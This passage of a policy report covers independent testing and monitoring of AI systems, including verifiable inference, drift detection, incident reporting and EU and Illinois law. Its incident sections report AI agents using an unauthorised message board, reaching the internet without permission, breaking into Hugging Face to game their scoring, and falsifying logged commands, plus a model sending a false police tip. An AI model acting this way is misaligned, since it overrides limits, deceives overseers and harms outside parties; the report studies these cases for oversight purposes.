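4. When a user later sends the model a question, the model again runs in protected hardware, which compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The user receives the answer with a signed record and can check that it came from the tested model.

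The fourth step deals with companies that show auditors one model and sell another. *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related tool for repeatedly testing a high-risk system after release. The tool chooses test inputs and times at random and disguises the inputs, which makes it harder for a provider to prepare.

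The prototype from Schnabl and colleagues was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, at 1.84 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Most of the difference arose because the protected area had no graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. A signed score for the compressed model also can't stand in for a score for the uncompressed one, because the compressed model got 51.4% of questions right on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed model got 58.9%.

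Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers makes a false result less likely, but then a single compromised chip can leak the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the provider again publishes a fingerprint of its model, but each answer now comes with a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

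But the proof takes a long time to produce. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. For the version with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds of proving for each pass through the model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days to prove, plus another 23 days of preparation.

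The 2026 paper offers a method that needs less computation, with evidence that takes milliseconds to produce and check. But it reveals only the values along one path through the network, so it is closer to a spot check than a full proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and keeps the checking time constant. The constant checking time helps the user, but the provider still has to compute the proof. For now, protected hardware is more practical for language models. Proofs may become practical sooner for many high-risk tools, such as credit-scoring formulas, because they are far smaller.

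Neither method shows that the test was a good one. If Epic had run its original sepsis test in protected hardware, the chip would have signed the same figures, based on the same unhelpful definition of sepsis. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that a hospital has chosen a sensible alert threshold or that its staff read the alerts.

### Outsiders without a contract

Researchers and journalists have found many faults without asking permission. Reuters exposed Meta's handling of the Japanese searches, and the study of legal research tools described earlier required little more than asking questions and reading the answers carefully. These outsiders can publish what they like, but they usually have the least access and legal protection.

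The terms of service for many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). Some developers have targeted researchers over their findings, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their work. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose an account or face a lawsuit, even if the company later fixes the flaw they found.

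Outsiders who depend on a company's cooperation have other problems. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which a platform changed its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers, delayed data it had promised, or supplied data with errors that undermined published work.

The main proposal is a safe harbour, a promise by companies or a legal rule that protects people who test systems in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want it to apply only to those who follow established good practice, so that it doesn't shield careless or malicious testers. Computer security offers a partial model. Researchers there often report a flaw privately, sometimes through a government body, so that the company can fix it before publication. But *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* notes that they still face legal threats, and that some companies' programmes that reward bug reports restrict the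 research they are meant to encourage.

A safe harbour that protects testers from lawsuits would help most with products that anyone can use, such as chatbots. It would help much less with hiring or credit tools, because outsiders cannot query them. A rejected applicant who suspects bias needs somebody with a right to see the employer's records, and a safe harbour does not grant that right.

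## How is a system monitored after release, and when must it be tested again?

Even a tester with full access examines a system at one point in time, and the conditions in which it is used can change soon afterwards. When Covid-19 reached the United States in early 2020, many hospitals were using Epic's original sepsis model. Members of the Michigan team that tested the model also counted its alerts at 24 hospitals. Nobody had changed the model, but daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived. The hospitals also had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Michigan Medicine switched its alerts off that April.

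Monitoring after release is meant to catch such problems, and the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to do it. How well it works depends on what has changed and how soon anyone learns whether the system's outputs were correct.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make the system perform worse. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of glucose-monitoring software that is trained on data from obese younger men and then used for older men who are not obese. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but the training data included few people like the new users.

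In concept drift, the relation between a system's inputs and the correct output changes. For example, a fever, a cough and low oxygen suggested different diagnoses in April 2020 than in January, because COVID-19 had spread.

A condition can also become rarer or more common, which makes predicted risks too high or too low even if the software still ranks patients correctly. Sharon Davis of Vanderbilt University and colleagues found this pattern in 2017. They built seven models that predicted kidney injury from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then ran them on the next nine years of admissions. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed nothing. (These were research models that doctors did not use, so the study shows ageing without any effect of the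 models on care.)

Some sudden changes are faults in the data supply. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in different units, a normal result of 1 becomes 88. This can look like drift on a chart, but the fix is to convert the units, and retraining the model would only hide the fault.

### Checks on inputs and outputs

The easiest way to monitor a system is to compare its recent inputs with those from an earlier period. This does not require diagnoses or other outcomes, so it can reveal a change in measurement units within a day.

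Input checks produce many false alarms, because most changes in a hospital's patients do no harm. A hospital that tests 22 inputs separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about one false alarm each time it runs the tests. It could instead combine the inputs into a single test, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests on data with more dimensions need larger samples and can be worse at detecting a real change.

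Input checks can also miss concept drift entirely. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a classifier running on simulated mental-health data. Its precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors compared all 22 inputs with their earlier distributions, but none gave a reliable signal. The simulation was meant to promote a method of finding such weaknesses before release, but the result is expected when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes and the inputs themselves barely do.

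Output checks track what the system produces, such as the share of patients it flags. A count of alerts would have revealed the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020. But alerts should also increase when illness really rises, so a count alone cannot show whether the model is failing. The count can also stay steady while the system flags the wrong people. A hiring tool that shortlists the top fifth of applicants will have the same selection rate every week, however bad its choices become.

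### Performance against confirmed outcomes

To find out whether a system is still right, someone has to compare its outputs with what actually happened. Suppose a clinical alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of true cases, and this falls to 65%. The hospital wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and that detects the fall 80% of the time if it has happened. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

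*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]²

The two multipliers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.658 + 0.402 = 1.06. Dividing it by 0.15 and squaring the result gives about 50 cases. At five cases a week, the hospital needs about ten weeks to collect them.

The hospital could raise the alarm if the alert caught 35 or fewer of 50 cases. Because cases come in whole numbers, this rule gives a false alarm about 6% of the time and detects the fall about 81% of the time. During those ten weeks, the weakened alert will miss seven or eight patients it would previously have caught.

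Ten weeks is also optimistic because it assumes that all 50 cases come after the fall. If the hospital checks its cases in blocks of 50 and the fall happens halfway through a block, the chance of an alarm at the end of that block is only about 40%.

Late outcomes add to the delay. If doctors need six weeks to confirm a diagnosis, a ten-week delay becomes 16 weeks. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested this with a classifier that processed 300 people a day. When the true outcomes were available at once, an outcome check gave an alarm shortly after precision began to fall. With a one-week delay, the alarm lagged the decline by several steps. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the check never gave an alarm during the simulation. Lenders have the same problem, since they may not know for years whether a borrower will repay.

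A hospital could get an answer sooner by accepting more false alarms, but five checks a year on each of 20 tools would produce about five false alarms a year, and staff who investigate several of these may take the next alarm less seriously. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* describes a trade-off among false alarms, delay, the number of outcomes someone has to confirm, and how finely the results are broken down.

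The calculation also requires the hospital to know which cases its alert missed. If doctors order the decisive test only for patients the alert flags, the missed cases never enter the records and measured sensitivity stays near 100%. The hospital can test a random sample of the other patients, but if one in 100 of them has the condition, it must test 1,000 people to find about ten missed cases.

### When an alert changes the outcome

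When an alert leads to successful treatment, it can look less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients will deteriorate without early treatment. The alert flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents the deterioration in 40. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of whom had been flagged, so the alert's measured sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%. The 40 patients who avoided deterioration count as false alarms. A hospital running the test above would probably conclude that the alert had got worse. If the provider then retrained the model on these records, the model would learn to rate patients like those 40 as low risk.

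The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. This may have happened in the tests of Epic's second sepsis model, where an alert could prompt the orders that counted towards the definition of sepsis.

The cleanest solution is to hide the scores from staff for a while, as the Massachusetts researchers did, or to withhold alerts for a random fraction of patients. This is easy to defend before a hospital relies on the tool, but much harder once doctors believe that the alerts save lives. A cheaper but weaker option is to have clinicians review a sample of records and judge what would probably have happened without the alert. Hospitals can also track treatment patterns, delays and patients' outcomes directly, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends alongside checks on the model. However, death rates may change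 for reasons that have little to do with the software.

### Breaking results down by group

Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, but only for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, and that the condition is equally common in all groups. The hospital sees one confirmed case from this group every two weeks. Collecting 50 cases would take almost two years, and by then the provider may have replaced the software several times.

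The overall figure is even less useful here because it falls only from 80% to 78.5%, and detecting a change that small takes about 4,500 cases, or 17 years. Testing every group separately brings back the problem of false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round is 40%.

Twenty similar hospitals that pooled their data would collect 50 cases from the smaller group in five weeks. This is a good reason for the provider, or another body that receives data from many sites, to do this part of the monitoring. Pooling does not help detect a fault at one hospital, though, because data from the other 19 would mask it.

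Whoever monitors a system also has to choose a measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. When researchers ran the two definitions of fairness through an automated monitoring tool, the results supported each side's claim under its own definition, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

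Vadlamani and colleagues propose writing each requirement as a measurable constraint, continuously estimating the risk that the system is violating it, and intervening when that risk exceeds a set threshold. Their paper does not test the idea on a product in use. Their method improves on a dashboard that shows a single accuracy figure without its uncertainty. But they would count an audit as a success if it led to an update that then passed, and a provider could achieve that by improving the monitored measure while making something unmeasured worse.

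### Complaints and incident reports

Many problems have no outcome that is easy to count. Vadlamani and colleagues use a list from NIST that includes data pipeline failures, the way staff respond to outputs, attacks, legal violations and wider social effects. User complaints are often the first sign of these problems, because users can report something that no one had thought to measure.

But people complain only about what they notice. A rejected job applicant sees only a polite email, and a patient whose tumour the software missed may blame the disease. Staff may find it easier to work around a bad tool than to report it. Babic and colleagues imagine triage software so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors wouldn't consider this a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator would hear about it. A fall in complaints can therefore mean that the tool has improved or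 that people have stopped using it.

Incident reports are more formal. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Those products were not necessarily worse than the others, because their makers may have been more conscientious about reporting. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* reaches the same conclusion about medical software in general, because an unknown number of events go unreported.

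The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which matters more for AI than for most devices because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The date was missing from 32% of the reports and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general.

Some of the classifications are misleading too. The database recorded two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. An "injury" involving heart-scan software resulted from an analyst's mistake. A remote patient monitor had only two reports, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by number of reports. Both were filed as malfunctions, but in both cases the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

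The main problem with relying on reports is that many AI failures show up only across many patients, so filling in the forms better would not solve it. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, and no one files a report because no single case reveals the error.

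They suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on changes to training data and to the conditions in which people use the device. This would help hospitals work out why a tool had got worse. They accept, though, that manufacturers will not know about every change. They also discuss labels that describe the people a manufacturer tested a device on. A Californian clinic could learn from such a label that a tool had been tested only on middle-aged white men in New York, but not that the tool had started to drift.

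### Changes planned in advance

Monitoring can show that a system needs a repair, but every repair creates a new version that the original tests did not cover. Manufacturers might leave known faults in place if every new version needed fresh approval, but if no new version needed it, the original approval would soon provide very little assurance about the system in use.

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA clearance before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. FDA guidance divides a plan into three parts. The example in the table uses the invented X-ray tool from the safety case above.

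| Part of the plan | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the tool to read images from a new make of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will gather data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks | Use 300 urgent scans from hospitals that supplied no training data; release the update only if it flags at least 280 |
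| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the manufacturer will control the risks | Retraining could harm performance on older scanners, so repeat the old tests and keep the previous version ready |

The manufacturer can release the retrained tool under the plan if it flags 285 of the 300 scans and passes the other tests, but not if it flags 275. The plan would not cover a version that also looked for broken ribs, because that is a new use.

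The pass mark of 280 is strict enough for a single attempt, because a version that really flags only 90% of urgent scans has about a 3% chance of reaching it. But if the manufacturer trains ten such versions and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require the manufacturer to record failed attempts.

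The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the X-ray tool for a new scanner would not count if the provider had described and assessed the change in its original documents. Offering a tool for adults as one for children would require a new assessment because it changes the intended purpose.

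Providers benefit from planning ahead under both the American and European rules. The FDA reviews an American provider's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas many European providers, including most makers of hiring tools, will assess their own systems and decide themselves whether a later change is substantial.

Neither rule covers drift, because both apply only when somebody changes the system. For example, the sepsis model that sent hospitals too many alerts in 2020 was the same software as the month before. Retesting an unchanged system depends on monitoring it and deciding beforehand which results would require a new test.

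### Updates by a supplier

A provider can plan only for changes that it knows about. If its tool relies on a general-purpose model run by another company, and that company updates the model without changing its name, the tool can suddenly behave differently even though the provider has not changed any code. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. It would be much harder to notice if a screening tool began giving slightly higher scores to confident CVs.

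A European provider could not have planned for an update it did not know about, so the update may be a substantial modification, but only if it affects compliance. The provider has to test the tool to find out whether the law requires a reassessment, but it may not know that a test is needed.

The provider can insist on a contract that guarantees a fixed version and notice before the supplier withdraws it. However, suppliers do retire old versions, and a small software firm has little bargaining power with a large AI company. The signed fingerprints described earlier could prove that a model had changed, but would not show whether the change mattered.

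The provider can also run the same set of cases through the tool every night and compare the results. If an update changes the outcome for 2% of applicants, a set of 200 typical applications has a 98% chance of including at least one whose result changes. Because language models can answer the same question differently between runs, the provider first has to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. This check needs no confirmed outcomes, so it is much faster than waiting to see how new employees perform. But it shows only that the tool has changed, so the provider still has to repeat the original tests to learn whether it is worse.

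### Noticing an incident

Monitoring should also catch single serious events. Two incidents in 2026 show that detection can be slow even at companies with detailed logs and large technical staffs. Both involved general-purpose models that AI companies were running internally.

On 18 July, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them.

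Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this kind of case had minimal impact. That seems fair, but in Philadelphia the spam label limited the harm, not Anthropic's monitoring. The recipients had no reason to look for the tip, so they depended on Anthropic to find the problem and disclose it.

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble earlier but did not understand them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal server, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff closed one security hole, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests, but the leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been using the server to communicate.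 Within days the agents had set up a new message board and broken into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An automated alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

The company therefore had the crucial observation about seven weeks before that alert, but the people who needed it had not received it. The same could easily happen in a hospital if radiographers know about a new scanner and the IT department knows that alerts have doubled, but nobody connects the two facts.

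Searches of old records can also miss incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The search found three cases, but it had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic discovered the omission only while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

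The wider search is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of it. A method that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also alike, since all came from tests built by the same partner. Planting varied artificial incidents among the transcripts would have been a better check.

### Investigating an incident

After an incident is found, the next step is to work out its cause, because the remedy depends on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. It concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their test, which had been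 the obvious explanation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to give up would address that cause, whereas locking up the answers would not.

The investigation also raised doubts about logs as evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes were small and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful attempt to rewrite a transcript afterwards. Still, a log is weaker evidence if the system it describes can alter it. Most high-risk tools cannot alter their logs, but tools built on capable agents might be able to.

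The investigators had narrow access, but OpenAI expanded it somewhat as they worked. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited the team back twice, the second time to provide more complete transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps. On that last visit, the investigators found that they had misunderstood a term used throughout the agents' messages, a mistake that would have stayed in the report if they had made only a single short visit.

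OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, and its agreement with the investigators limited the subject to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In a post with the same title as the report, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) lists what the investigation left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were any good. A hospital or regulator would probably have asked about those first. The investigators also had to review about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

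METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to do the analysis. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about this.

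Soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them. Common records would make it easier to notice when several companies have the same problem. But a company can misunderstand its own incidents, as OpenAI did in May. If each company decides which of its incidents are serious, the ones it misunderstands may never reach an outside investigator.

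## Which laws and agreements now require independent testing or monitoring?

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents, but providers may assess their own systems before release for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but only of companies that train the largest general-purpose models. Neither law requires outside testing of an ordinary hiring tool, but New York City requires outside bias audits of some hiring tools.

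### Before a system goes on sale in Europe

A provider has to build a high-risk system to meet the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider also writes technical documentation to show that the system meets them, including a plan for monitoring the system after release. The system then goes through a conformity assessment. If it passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for compliance. The provider also attaches the CE mark and, for most listed uses, enters the system in a largely public EU database.

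Article 43 determines who does the assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's consolidated text of the Act, includes the article's latest changes. For seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. The maker of the supermarket chain's CV-screening tool can therefore put a CE mark on it before any outsider has tested it.

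The eighth area is biometrics, which includes software that picks faces out of a crowd. A provider must have a notified body assess its system unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, in which case it can choose to do the assessment itself. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and the law presumes that a system built to them meets the requirements they cover. When the notified-body procedure applies and the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, acts as the notified body.

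AI in products such as medical devices and lifts is assessed under the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The July 2026 amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied standards (or the Commission's own specifications) covering all the AI Act's requirements.

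A buyer can usually tell from the CE mark whether an outside assessor was involved, because a notified body's identification number follows the mark. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by a delegated act, without a full new law. It first has to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Even when a provider assesses its own system, market surveillance authorities will have full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and test data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Few of the outside testers described earlier had this much access. But an authority can use these powers only on the systems it has time to examine. If it examined 20 of a country's 1,000 hiring tools each year, picked at random, a given tool would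 have about a 6% chance of being examined within three years.

Under the amendment, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, will be the sole authority for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both. Exceptions include product AI, critical infrastructure and the courts. A hiring tool would come under the AI Office if a large AI company built it on its own model, but under a national authority if a small firm built it on that same model. If a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it, but the provider still pays.

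### After release: a hiring tool and an X-ray tool

Article 26 covers deployers, Article 72 monitoring by providers, and Article 73 serious incidents. Their effects differ a lot between a hiring tool and a medical device.

Suppose the supermarket chain starts using a newly released CV-screening tool in January 2028. As the deployer, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to trained staff with real authority. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and stop using the tool.

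The provider has to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. The chain, as the deployer, holds much of that data. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the chain must inform the provider "where relevant", and Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Neither phrase clearly obliges the chain to send its hiring records, so a sensible provider would make this a requirement in the sales contract.

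Now suppose that on 1 March the chain discovers that the tool has been shortlisting women at 0.6 times the rate for men. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

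Only the breach of rights could apply here, and a ratio of 0.6 does not prove a breach, because an employer can sometimes justify a difference between groups. Someone at the chain or the provider has to make a legal judgement to decide whether there is an incident to report, and both have a reason to conclude that there isn't.

If the chain concludes that the tool has caused unlawful discrimination, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The provider must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the tool and the breach, and at most 15 days after it or, where applicable, the chain became aware of the incident, which in this case would be 16 March. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the tool in a way that could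 hide the cause without first telling the authorities. The authority informs the national bodies that enforce equality law, which can ask it for the provider's documentation. These bodies can therefore help the rejected applicants by obtaining evidence the applicants could not get themselves.

By contrast, the X-ray tool that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue will normally have been assessed as a medical device by a notified body, and its manufacturer can add the AI Act's monitoring to the plan it already runs under the device rules. The hospital has the same basic duties as the supermarket chain, including overseeing the system and keeping logs. However, the duty to inform people about the system covers only listed uses, so the Act requires the chain to tell its applicants but doesn't require the hospital to tell its patients.

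If the X-ray tool fails to flag a collapsed lung and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death through the reporting system for medical devices, not under the AI Act. For medical devices, Article 73 of the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law. If an investigation then showed that the tool missed collapsed lungs mainly in women, and that this broke equality law, the manufacturer would have to make a second report, to the authority the country has chosen. This avoids duplicate reports of ordinary device failures, but information about the same fault may end up in different offices, which is how OpenAI failed to connect its agents' message board with the break-in at Hugging Face.

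The incident rules work best for events that somebody notices. Finding errors that are visible only in data from many patients depends on the provider's monitoring under Article 72.

### The new dates

The main duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for outside assessment. They argued that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive.

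The lack of technical standards is a good reason to delay some of the duties. It is hard for a provider to show that its system is accurate enough while nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. But the amendment also postponed duties that need no technical standard, such as a supermarket's duties to tell applicants that software is screening them and to keep the software's logs for six months.

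Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. The exemption also covers deployers. If a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

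This exemption gives a provider a reason to leave an old system alone. A provider that improved a hiring tool could have to meet the full set of requirements, but it could keep selling the old version indefinitely without doing so. An unchanged system can still go wrong when the conditions around it change, as the sepsis alerts of 2020 showed, and the Act would not require an exempt provider to check for such failures. The exemption may not last long for software that providers update often, depending on how strictly the authorities interpret "significant".

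### When the monitoring duties begin

The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in products. On the wording alone, this is right, because the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. The original Act postponed the product rules "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The amendment deleted that phrase, so on paper it brought the monitoring of AI products forward by a year.

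In practice, the two articles on monitoring and reporting don't apply to any system yet. They bind providers of high-risk systems, and the part of Article 6 that defines those systems has been postponed. The monitoring is meant to check continued compliance with requirements that haven't started either. The exemption for older systems also covers everything now on the market unless its design changes significantly after the new dates. The better reading is therefore that providers must monitor and report from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products, though a cautious manufacturer might start sooner.

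The amendment also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template and a list of required elements by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, which would leave providers of listed systems three months to use it. Parliament and the Council wanted providers to be able to fit the plan to their own organisation. This flexibility is reasonable for a scheme that covers both lifts and exam software, but it lets providers choose what to measure. A hiring-software firm could propose a plan that tracks complaints and the weekly share of applicants shortlisted, which would miss most of the failures described in the last section. An authority could object that such a plan can't show continued compliance, but it would have to establish this separately for each firm.

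### Late standards and scarce assessors

By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the Act's high-risk rules. A published standard gives a provider legal protection only after the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. If the standards bodies miss their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable time, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

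The delay also means that more providers need a notified body, and member states have been slow to designate these bodies. A biometrics provider can assess itself only if there are standards (or common specifications) for it to apply. The same is true of manufacturers that want to skip an outside assessment under a product law.

The amendment is meant to speed this up. An organisation that certifies products under an existing law can apply once to be designated under both that law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for this. Meanwhile, it may assess the AI in those products if the authorities have already checked its independence and competence. It has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

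The article on this interim arrangement sets a deadline only for applying, so a body still waiting for its designation could keep certifying when manufacturers most need it. The preamble, however, describes the arrangement as lasting 18 months from July 2026. If that were a firm limit, the power would end six months before the product rules begin.

Designation will depend on the kind of system. A new annex lists codes for 11 groups of products, three kinds of biometric system and eight kinds of technology. To assess the X-ray tool, a body would need the code for medical devices and the one for machine learning on images. If the manufacturer rebuilt the tool on a general-purpose model, the body would also need the code for generative AI. The codes should keep bodies from certifying systems outside their expertise, but a manufacturer may find very few bodies with the right combination.

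Notified bodies will have to tell one another when they refuse or withdraw a certificate under the AI Act's own procedure. A biometrics provider that fails with one body can still approach another, but the second will know about the failure. This partly solves the problem of providers commissioning several tests and publishing only the pass, although customers don't get the same information.

### Illinois: a yearly audit

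Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, which goes further than the transparency and safety laws that California and New York already had (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

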